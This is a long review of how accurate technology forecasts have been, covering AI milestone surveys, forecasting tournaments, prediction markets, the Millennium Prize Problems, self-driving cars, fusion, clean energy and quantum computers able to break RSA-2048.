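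Self-assessment seems to raise scores. Andy Hinesight, a futurist's blog, reports accuracy of about 67% for the futurist and colleagues, and the futurist describes Albright's result as cold water in the face. Luu's grades are probably closer to what a sceptical outsider would give, but they come from one person with a strict standard and a low opinion of the method being graded. Grades from several people who didn't know whose predictions they were reading would be more convincing.

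### How many years off

When the predicted event did happen, Mullins's forecasts missed the year by about six years on average across all methods, and most had horizons of more than 20 years. The average event came about one year earlier than forecast. These figures cover only forecasts that came true, so a company that used them to put six years either side of a 25-year forecast would be ignoring the 44% of forecasts that hadn't come true at all.

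Some shorter-range forecasts have been more accurate. Kott and Perconti cite a project whose ten-year forecasts of when a technology would reach 30% adoption were off by an average of "+3/-1 years". The graders apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when each technology had reached that level.

Very few of these forecasts gave a median date. Kahn and Wiener set a deadline of 2000 for everything, Kott and Perconti tested a deadline of 2020, and most of Mullins's documents named a year without a probability. RAND's medians are the main exception, but the published checks of them either ignored the dates or scored them by a rule that doesn't suit medians.

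Another exception is a 1975 Delphi forecast of manufacturing, reprinted in Baudin (2020). The panel's median dates were 1980 for software that would automate and optimise every step in making a part, 1985 for whole factories run by a central computer, and 1990 for most new machine tools being built into such systems. Baudin, who writes about factories, thinks these dates put current claims about "Industry 4.0" in perspective, since companies were still presenting much the same vision as the future 35 years after 1985. Because the three medians are related and cover one industry, they amount to roughly one piece of evidence, which supports the same conclusion as the 39 missing events on Mullins's list.

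## AI milestones: dates given and what happened

Most of the technologies on those old lists arrived late or not at all. AI forecasts made since 2016 have often given dates that were too late, though not in every field. They are also easier to score, because many included probabilities.

The longest record comes from the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues. Besides asking about high-level machine intelligence, they asked when 32 narrower milestones would become feasible, from folding laundry to winning the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. At least 24 researchers forecast each milestone, some by naming years and others by giving probabilities. They answered in May and June 2016, so the ten-year mark passed in early summer 2026.

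### The first grading

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, graded the answers of those who had named years. Because "feasible" allowed a leading laboratory a year to build the system, in February 2023 he compared public results with what the experts had expected after five and a half years. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, against about nine expected. The ten were:

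- winning at poker
- sorting very long lists
- writing simple Python code
- grouping unfamiliar objects
- filming a scene from a new angle
- transcribing speech
- explaining its own moves in a game
- answering three types of factual question.

Levermore's verdicts give the experts a Brier score of 0.21. (One of the two published copies of his post gives 0.19, but the score calculated from the dates in his table is 0.21.) The score worsened to about 0.27 when he moved every date 1.5 times further away, and to 0.29 when he moved every date 1.5 times nearer. So on average, the experts were about right on the speed of AI progress.

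They were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Giving every milestone the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although that would have required knowing in advance how many would happen. The predicted order was still somewhat accurate. When Levermore randomly shuffled the dates among the milestones, the score was 0.31. That shuffle was unlucky, but the average one would score about 0.27, which is still clearly worse than 0.21.

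### Ten years on

Among the experts who named years, the median date was ten years away or less for 28 of the 32 milestones. The other four were translating a newly discovered language (20 years), writing a bestselling book (30 years), the Putnam math competition (35 years) and proving top-level theorems (50 years). When Grace and colleagues combined the answers to both wordings of the question, only 20 milestones fell within ten years.

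The ten milestones that AI had reached by 2023 still count. These are the others for which there is something to argue about:

| Milestone | 50% chance after | Verdict in late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 7 years | Met | Chatbots have done this since 2023 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 10 years | Met | A robot has run much further at a faster pace |
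| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 years | Met | AI now solves much harder problems |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 50 years | Disputable | People chose the best-known theorems |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 10 years | Disputable | One song reached the Hot 100 |
| Compose a song that passes for a new one by Taylor Swift | 10 years | Disputable | It has to fool experienced listeners |
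| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 7 years | Disputable, probably met | It has to work for most texts and most popular languages |
| Do telephone banking as well as a person | 6 years | Disputable | It must not annoy customers more than a person does |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 10 years | Disputable, probably met | It has to fool an expert |
| Recognise an object after one labelled picture | 8 years | Disputable, probably met | It has to match a person in all sorts of scenes |
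| Play a random computer game like a novice after ten minutes | 10 years | Disputable | Results differ greatly between games |

In early 2023, Levermore judged that AI had not yet met the essay milestone. Alexander graded the same list later that year in *Through a Glass Darkly* and judged that it had, which matches the experts' median date.

The robot race milestone came nearly as close to its forecast date. In April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). At that pace 5 km takes just under 12 minutes, compared with about 12 and a half for the fastest people. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) reports that the robot steered itself and that a remote-controlled robot finished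 two minutes sooner. The race was for robots, so a strict reading of the milestone could still require a direct race against the best human runners.

The evidence that AI can now meet the Putnam milestone is indirect but strong. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. AI has since settled problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. The experts' median date for the milestone was 2051, and they gave a 10% chance of success by 2031.

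The theorem milestone is harder to judge because the wording requires a machine to work "routinely and autonomously" and to generate the theorems as well as prove them. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that passed formal checkers. But people had posed those questions, and several readers told Planned Obsolescence that the agents couldn't yet explain their results well enough to write the papers. A strict grader can therefore say the milestone hasn't been met. Even so, AI has done most of what the milestone describes in a fifth of the time the experts expected.

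Whether AI has met the music milestone depends on a chart position. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026) calls the rapper's single the first AI-generated hit on the Hot 100, but 60 of that chart's places are below the Top 40. The milestone requires only a song *good enough* to reach the Top 40, and a song's success also depends on who releases it.

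The evidence on random computer games is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar game-like puzzles suggest that it learns faster than most people, but Claude Opus 4.7 needed about 112,000 steps over several months to finish *Pokémon Red*, a longer game. A newer Claude model, however, finished a remake in about 50 hours.

The remaining eleven milestones are best classed as "not shown", because Levermore and Alexander both judged them unmet in 2023 and no later result clearly settles them. Five are games: StarCraft, *Angry Birds*, Go with no more practice than a human champion gets, every Atari game, and half the Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. Two are robot tasks, folding laundry and assembling any LEGO set. The others are writing a bestseller, working out the physical laws of a virtual world, and two ways of learning an unknown language.

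### What the ten-year scores look like

AI has therefore clearly reached 13 of the 32 milestones, or 21 if we count every disputable one. To estimate how many the experts expected within ten years, we can draw straight lines between each milestone's 10%, 50% and 90% dates and read off its probability at ten years. For the three milestones whose 90% date fell before then, the table uses a probability of 95%.

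| Field | Milestones | Expected after ten years | Clearly met | Met if disputable ones count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and writing | 12 | 6.3 | 6 | 9 |
| Mathematics, code and science | 5 | 2.1 | 3 | 4 |
| Images | 3 | 2.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Music | 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 2 |
| Games | 7 | 5.3 | 1 | 2 |
| Robots | 3 | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 32 | about 18.5 | 13 | 21 |

The total again looks accurate, since 18.5 falls between 13 and 21. But the experts expected AI to reach five of the seven game milestones, and it has reached only one or two. In mathematics, AI has progressed much faster than they expected.

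Because of these misses, the ten-year forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.31 on the strict verdicts and 0.30 on the lenient ones, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The forecasts gave nine milestones at least a 90% chance of happening within ten years, so about eight should have happened. Four clearly have, and telephone banking may be a fifth. The other four are StarCraft, *Angry Birds*, the 20-minute Atari test and laundry. If the forecasts were accurate and the nine outcomes independent, a result this poor would happen less than 1% of the time. In 2023, Alexander found only one milestone, *Angry Birds*, that had missed its 90% date.

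This score may be too harsh, because the survey asked only what would be *feasible*. A company that can produce new mathematics could presumably build, within a year, a system that wins at *Angry Birds*, but it has little reason to. If we count all five unshown games as feasible, along with the disputable milestones, the score improves to about 0.22. Whether the experts' ten-year record is rather good or worse than useless therefore depends largely on how we count a few video games that hardly anyone still works on. Laundry is a more convincing miss, because a robot that folded clothes as fast as a shop assistant would have plenty of buyers.

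All these scores use only the answers of researchers who named years. Those who gave probabilities instead would have expected fewer than 18 milestones by now. For example, they gave a Top 40 song a 27.5% chance within ten years, while the researchers who named years gave it 50%.

### The same questions in 2022

Grace and her team repeated the milestone questions in summer 2022, and the new answers were much less accurate. By Alexander's count, nine milestones happened earlier than the 2022 median date, and none happened on time or later. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early.

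AI had already reached some of the milestones before the survey. A program had beaten poker champions in 2019, but the typical respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027. Respondents may have assumed the survey wouldn't ask about something that already existed. That wouldn't explain the forecasts for five more milestones, which the judges thought ChatGPT reached when it came out about three months after the survey. The experts' median forecasts had put those five between four and ten years away.

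Alexander suggests that respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, such as five to ten for something moderately hard, and give much the same number whenever someone asks. If so, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because moderately hard tasks did happen to take five to ten years from 2016. His comparison of the two surveys, six years apart, gives the theory some support. The median milestone's date moved three years later. It should have moved six years if respondents always gave the same number, and not at all if nothing had changed their minds.

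But respondents did take some account of the news. Their date for the Putnam moved from 2051 to 2027, and their date for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037, both in the right direction. Their date for the robot race moved from 2026 to 2032, but the 2016 group's date turned out to be right.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. It brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts, who made forecasts and then tried to persuade each other to change them. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

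| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would give about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' forecasts about 1 in 32,000. But all four resulted from the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than four.

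Still, both groups underestimated progress on every one of these questions. In the same tournament they overestimated progress in clean energy, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

### A one-year test

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly readers of its newsletter and followers on social media. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results:

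| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
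| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts are good. All five scores rose a lot in the single year they cover, so a forecast of no change would have done badly. The errors were in both directions, with progress in software slower than forecast and progress in hacking faster.

The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the errors offset each other when the two groups were combined.

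The revenue forecast was too low partly because its starting figure was out of date. The $4.7 billion figure relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure therefore explains about 40% of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The rest of the gap arose because respondents underestimated growth, which was almost fivefold in a year.

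Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On four of the five benchmarks, between 76% and 87% of these ranges did, which is about right. The figure was 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Many respondents set their revenue ranges too low, even though they expected AI to transform the world within a few years. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as the rest.

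*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one.

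Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, known as LEAP, for the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts from 277 experts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. On a straight line between the last two figures, the chance reaches 50% in mid-2038.

The experts disagreed widely. A quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030. For 2040, Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. One skeptic cited the Clay Institute's president, who thought AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

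OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. He developed the proof with Anthropic's model Claude in a form that a computer can check, and independent checkers verified it the next day. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's AI also produced the first half of what the Yang–Mills problem requires.

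#### How the fine print changes the score

Under the panel's rules, a problem counts as solved when the Clay Institute says it is. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication. A solution from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no".

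Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, anticipated this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that the waiting period made 2027 nearly impossible, and he gave it 2%. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040. Because of the waiting period, the median expert's 10% for 2027 will be scored as slightly too high, even though AI solved two of the problems with more than a year to spare.

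The 2030 question remains uncertain because the Clay Mathematics Institute may take years to award the prize. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced the prize in 2010. A similar delay now would run past 2030. However, three days after OpenAI's announcement, the institute described the Navier–Stokes problem as "apparently" settled, which suggests the institute may move faster this time.

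The waiting period explains only part of the forecast's error about AI. If every expert allowed exactly two years for it, they gave a 20% chance of a published solution by the end of 2028 and a 60% chance by the end of 2038. The median would then be mid-2036, which is still ten years too late.

#### Markets and Metaculus

Other forecasters did no better. Metaculus had several questions on when AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The pages for *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) and a Navier–Stokes question (Metaculus, 2021) show medians for related questions. Mantic's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* reproduces the bets of Manifold's traders on five-year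 periods. Octagon AI lists Kalshi's "yes" and "no" prices, with midpoints of 30.5% for a prize before 2030 and 54% for one before 2035.

| Event | Forecast from | Median | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone solves the next problem | Metaculus, November 2025 | September 2031 | September 2026 |
| Someone solves the Riemann hypothesis | Metaculus, November 2025 | December 2059 | November 2026 |
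| Someone proves that Navier–Stokes solutions can break down | Metaculus, October 2025 | 2081 | September 2026 |
| AI solves a problem | Manifold, July 2025 | late 2032 | September 2026 |
| AI solves a problem alone and a journal publishes it | Metaculus, June 2026 | December 2035 | Solved, but the rule also requires a journal |
| The institute awards the next prize | Kalshi, early 2026 | early 2034 | Not yet |

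The most extreme dates come from very few people, only 12 for the Navier–Stokes question and 21 for the Riemann question. Forecasters on the Navier–Stokes question, which was dated 2081, also had to allow for the possibility that solutions never break down, which would make it impossible to prove that they do. The quartile range for that question ran from 2034 to after 2121.

The Metaculus date for AI working alone moved in the wrong direction, from December 2033 in January 2025 to August 2035 in August 2025 and December 2035 in June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement. Most of this shift came from time passing without the event. In January 2025 forecasters gave a 39% chance before 2030. With a constant hazard rate, 17 months without the event would have cut that to about 30%, and the figure in June 2026 was 26.5%. There were fewer than 20 forecasters, and they had not raised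 their estimate even though AI had won gold at the Olympiad in that time.

The Metaculus question *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* drew 182 forecasters, who put the chance at 58% in an undated reading. That is hard to reconcile with the site's separate question on when the next problem would be solved, where the forecast was only a 25% chance of a solution by October 2028.

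### Forecasts overtaken within weeks

Two other forecasts from the expert panel became outdated even sooner. One was for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

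This was a smaller leap than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five. With so few problems, one lucky answer adds almost seven percentage points to a score. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts had in effect allowed five years for models to solve a handful more.

The other forecast used METR's time horizon, which measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can do. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. On 20 April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what the record would be at the end of the year, and the median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed,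 METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

In 18 days, the record had passed the public's forecast and was 84% of the way to the experts'. The forecasters were roughly right about the size of the next increase but expected it to take eight months. The median forecast dates for an 80% horizon of eight hours were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Even if the record doubled only once a year from 3.1 hours, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

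### A general lean, or a difference between fields?

The average date in the 2016 survey was about right, because games and laundry took longer than expected while mathematics took far less time. This suggests that AI forecasters were not simply too cautious. Making every date earlier would have improved the forecast for the Putnam mathematics competition but worsened the one for laundry.

The later evidence points much more towards forecast dates being too late, but it comes from a narrower set of fields, nearly all of it from mathematics, programming and questions answered in text. A computer can often check answers in these fields, so a model can practise endlessly. Several optimists on the expert panel gave this as a reason to expect progress on the Millennium problems. A model can't practise folding a shirt in the same way. None of the big surprises since 2022 involved a robot, although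 the half-marathon shows that progress in robotics isn't always slow.

Planned Obsolescence compares one forecaster's predictions about AI across five areas. In January 2026 the forecaster chose an easier and a harder task in each area, giving the easier ones an 80% chance and the harder ones a 20% chance of being done by the end of the year. By mid-August, AI was well ahead of schedule in mathematics, where it could solve the hardest Olympiad problem. It was a bit ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on track in making videos and organising events, though nobody had seen an AI plan a wedding.

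The author concluded that AI was reaching the tasks 30% to 50% faster than predicted. That may be a little strong. Four of the five easier tasks were expected to be done by December, and AI had clearly or probably done three by August. One of the five harder tasks was expected to be done, and AI had arguably done one. A well-calibrated forecaster could easily have got the same results. The author also points out that people pick milestones that are easy to specify, and that such tasks are easier for AI. This applies to most forecast questions.

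Much of the later evidence also leaves out milestones that are still open, which makes forecast dates look too late. This problem affects the Millennium, LiveCodeBench and METR forecasts. It affects even the Olympiad question, which asked for the year of the first gold medal. If no system had won by 2025, the question would still be open and the 2.3% would not be cited as evidence.

The 2016 milestones at the ten-year mark and the AI Digest survey are safer evidence, because their forecasts came due on set dates, regardless of what had happened. Both contain errors in each direction. The tournament's three benchmark questions, unlike its other questions, asked for a score instead of a year, and both groups' forecasts were too low on all three. A planner therefore has good grounds for moving a forecast date for mathematics or programming earlier, though nobody can yet measure well how much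 earlier. The grounds for moving a date for household robots earlier are much weaker.

The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters gave it 1%.

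## Dates for self-driving cars, fusion, clean energy and quantum computers

Somebody has to build a robotaxi service or a fusion plant, pay for it and usually get a licence for it before it counts as a success, and each step can take years, whereas a maths program only has to work once on existing computers. Forecast dates for technologies that have to be built might therefore be too early more often than dates for software.

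News reports tend to mix three kinds of date. A promoter's target is a date a company announces, often while raising money. A project schedule gives the date on which engineers will finish if every stage takes as long as planned. A forecaster's median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the technology has an even chance of arriving. Targets and schedules don't allow for that chance of a later arrival, so missing one isn't evidence of bad forecasting.

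### Self-driving cars

The best-known promises came from companies. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience its self-driving cars within five years. Google's project, since renamed Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, about three years late. In 2016 Ford promised a fleet of driverless taxis for 2021, but in 2022 it closed the venture developing them. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla launched its service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars in Austin, each with an employee on board.

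Metaculus forecasters were more cautious. Some of the site's questions use the car industry's levels of automation. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a limited area, and a Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere.

| Milestone | Forecast made | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous cars before 2018 | early 2016 | 35% | Didn't happen |
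| Level 3 on sale | before April 2021 | October 2022 | April 2021, 18 months early |
| Half of new US cars fully autonomous | by January 2020 | December 2031 | Open |
| Level 5 on sale | January 2025 | November 2029 | Open |

The group's 35% forecast answered *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018*, a question posted by the user zavaindar (2015). It was a mild miss, since the forecasters put 65% on the right answer. Assuming a constant hazard rate, a 35% chance in about two years implies a median date of early 2019, about a year and a half before Waymo's public launch.

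The Level 3 forecast, by contrast, was too late. Metaculus' *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed* gives a quartile range of August 2021 to August 2025, but the cars arrived four months before the lower quartile.

Forecasters may have been too optimistic about how fast self-driving cars would spread. Metaculus' *In what year will half of new cars sold in the US* (2017) had a median forecast of 2031, with a lower quartile of December 2027 and an upper quartile of February 2037. Five years after that question closed, Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a Level 5 (fully autonomous) car to be on sale until late 2029. If that later forecast is right and only Level 5 cars count, they would have to reach half of new car sales within about two years to meet the 2031 median.

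Robotaxis are spreading quickly from a small base. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, up from 250,000 in April 2025. In February 2026, Claims Journal (2026) put the figure at about 400,000 across six cities. If the next doubling also takes 11 months, Waymo will reach a million rides a week in February 2027.

Musk had promised Tesla's million cars for 2020. In November 2025, the median forecast for Tesla on *When will self-driving taxis be available to Metaculus users* (isinlor and casens, 2020) was June 2027.

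### Fusion

ITER is a fusion experiment that the European Union, the United States, China and four other partners are building in southern France. It is meant to release ten times as much heat as goes into its fuel, but it won't generate electricity. Physics World lists its successive dates for "first plasma", the first test of the reactor, and for the start of operation that replaced it:

| Year of the schedule | Date | Years ahead |
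|---|---|---|
| Before 2011 | 2016 | – |
| 2011 | 2019 | 8 |
| 2012 | 2020 | 8 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 |

By this count, ITER was further from starting in 2024 than it had been in 2011. But the last two dates are for different events. ITER (2024) describes the test planned for 2025 as brief, low in energy and of little scientific value, whereas 2034 is the start of 27 months of research on a more complete machine. The project's director, Pietro Barabaschi, who has an obvious interest in playing down the delay, calls the cancelled test "rather symbolic" in Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*.

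Milestones that appear in both schedules slipped less. Full magnetic energy moved from 2033 to 2036. Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel that a power plant would probably use, moved from 2035 to 2039. So eight years of work brought the deuterium–tritium date only four years closer, from 19 years ahead to 15. If work continues at half the planned speed, the remaining 15 years of planned work will take 30 years, until 2054.

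The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, has achieved net energy in a limited sense. It planned to reach ignition by the end of September 2012 and did so ten years late, in December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so a power plant would need a far higher ratio of energy output to input.

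No fusion plant was selling electricity in late 2026. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft from 2028, but that date is the company's own target. Forecasters have also been badly wrong about fusion. The median forecast of RAND's 1964 panel was 2000 or earlier, which was at least 26 years too early.

### Clean energy

The 2022 tournament that underestimated AI also asked about two clean-energy technologies. Participants forecast quantities for 2024 instead of dates, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared their medians with the results:

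| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters | Experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen cost 67% more than the superforecasters' median forecast and more than twice the experts' median. The superforecasters' forecast for carbon capture was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. If the amount captured doubled every year from 2024, it would reach the superforecasters' figure in 2029, five years late.

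These are large errors for forecasts made only about two years ahead. The carbon capture error may have come from relying on a company's announced opening date. In 2022 the oil company Occidental was planning to open a plant in Texas in late 2024 that would capture up to 0.5 million tonnes a year. Both medians are close to the capacity of that plant, which didn't open on time.

Across all the tournament's resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. They are still a useful check on any forecast that depends on an unfinished plant.

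### Quantum computers that can break RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is an encryption standard that protects websites and bank transactions. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime factors of a 617-digit number. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could find them quickly, but nobody has built one that large. Mosca (2015) estimated a one in seven chance that a quantum computer would break RSA-2048 by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. The first date has almost passed without such a machine, which is the outcome Mosca considered more likely.

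Since 2019 Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have surveyed quantum-computing experts nearly every year for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. They ask how likely someone is to build a machine that can factor a 2048-bit number in under 24 hours. The averages in this table come from their *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) and *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. *Predicting 2037* reports the 2022 count, and Ivezic's review, also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), adds details of the latest survey.

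| Survey | Experts | Average chance within 10 years | Experts who gave about 50% or more within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | – | 22 (55%) |
| 2024 | 32 | 19–34% | 21 (66%) |
| 2025 | 26 | 28–49% | 18 (69%) |

The ranges come from the width of the answer bands, not from disagreement among the experts. Each expert chooses one of seven bands, such as "about 50%", which covers 30% to 70%. Mosca and Piani calculate the lower average by placing every answer at the bottom of its band, and the upper average by placing every answer at the top.

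We can still estimate a median date by interpolating linearly between the averages. In the 2025 survey, the average probability was 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within 15. The upper average reaches 50% after about 10 years and the lower one after nearly 15, so the median is between roughly 2036 and 2040. In the 2024 survey, the lower average was 39% at 15 years and 60% at 20, which gives a median of about 2042, about two years later than the lower average gives in the 2025 survey.

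The upper ten-year average rose by 15 points, but a change in who answered could explain much of the rise. In 2024, 15 of 32 experts gave less than a 5% chance within ten years, compared with 7 of 26 in 2025. If six of those 15 had not replied in 2025 and all other answers had stayed the same, the upper average would still have risen from 34% to about 41%.

Each new survey's ten-year estimate also covers a later period. Ivezic notes that the surveys from 2019 to 2021 gave higher chances for the mid-2030s than the latest one, so experts can give a record ten-year estimate and still be less confident about 2035 than they were in 2019. Mosca and Piani attribute the dip in between to the pandemic and tighter funding. Their 2024 report discloses that both work for evolutionQ, which sells protection against quantum attacks.

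#### What smaller machines change

Recent estimates have greatly reduced the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, needed to break RSA-2048. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* gives the 2012 figure. The next two figures come from Gidney and Ekerå's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019) and Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (2025). Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports the designs of the start-up Oratomic, and Farkas's *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days* (2026) reports the designs of the company Alice & Bob.

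| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time to break RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 billion | – |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week |
| Oratomic, 2026, smallest design | 10,000 | 120 years |
| Oratomic, 2026, faster design | 100,000 | 97 days |
| Alice & Bob, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Alice & Bob, 2026, ten linked machines | 610,530 | 1.25 hours |

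Only the 2019 design and the ten linked machines clearly meet the survey's 24-hour limit. The headline figure of 23,000 qubits is for an easier milestone because it allows three days, although that would be fast enough for decrypting an old message. Alice & Bob's *Our estimate for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* (2026) also relies on the company's own type of qubit, with error rates that no machine of that size has demonstrated. The best quantum computers in 2026 have about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits (Gershteyn and Alber, *Quantum Horizon*, 2026).

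A lower requirement should bring the date forward, and we can estimate by how much. Gershteyn and Alber assume that the number of qubits on the best device doubles every 1 to 2.5 years. Cutting the requirement from 20 million to 1 million saves

log₂(20) ≈ 4.3 doublings,

or about 4 to 11 years.

But the full reduction would surprise only someone who expected the requirement to stay at 20 million qubits. The requirement had fallen 50-fold between 2012 and 2019, and six more years at that rate would have brought it to about 700,000, close to Gidney's 2025 result. Bernstein (2026) recalls warning in 2023 that people commonly ignore advances in algorithms. At the time, he gave a 50% chance of a public machine breaking RSA-2048 by 2032, and the same chance of a secret one doing so by 2029.

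Metaculus forecasters may have made the mistake he described. In January 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm* was April 2039, with quartiles of 2032 and 2054. The median later moved to July 2034, and the Metaculus page lists Gidney's paper among the reasons. The question requires factoring any one of a published list of numbers, the smallest of which has 330 bits, so the milestone is much easier than breaking RSA-2048. Bashir (2025) describes the change as a move from 2052 to 2034, but most of it happened before 2025, so before Gidney's paper.

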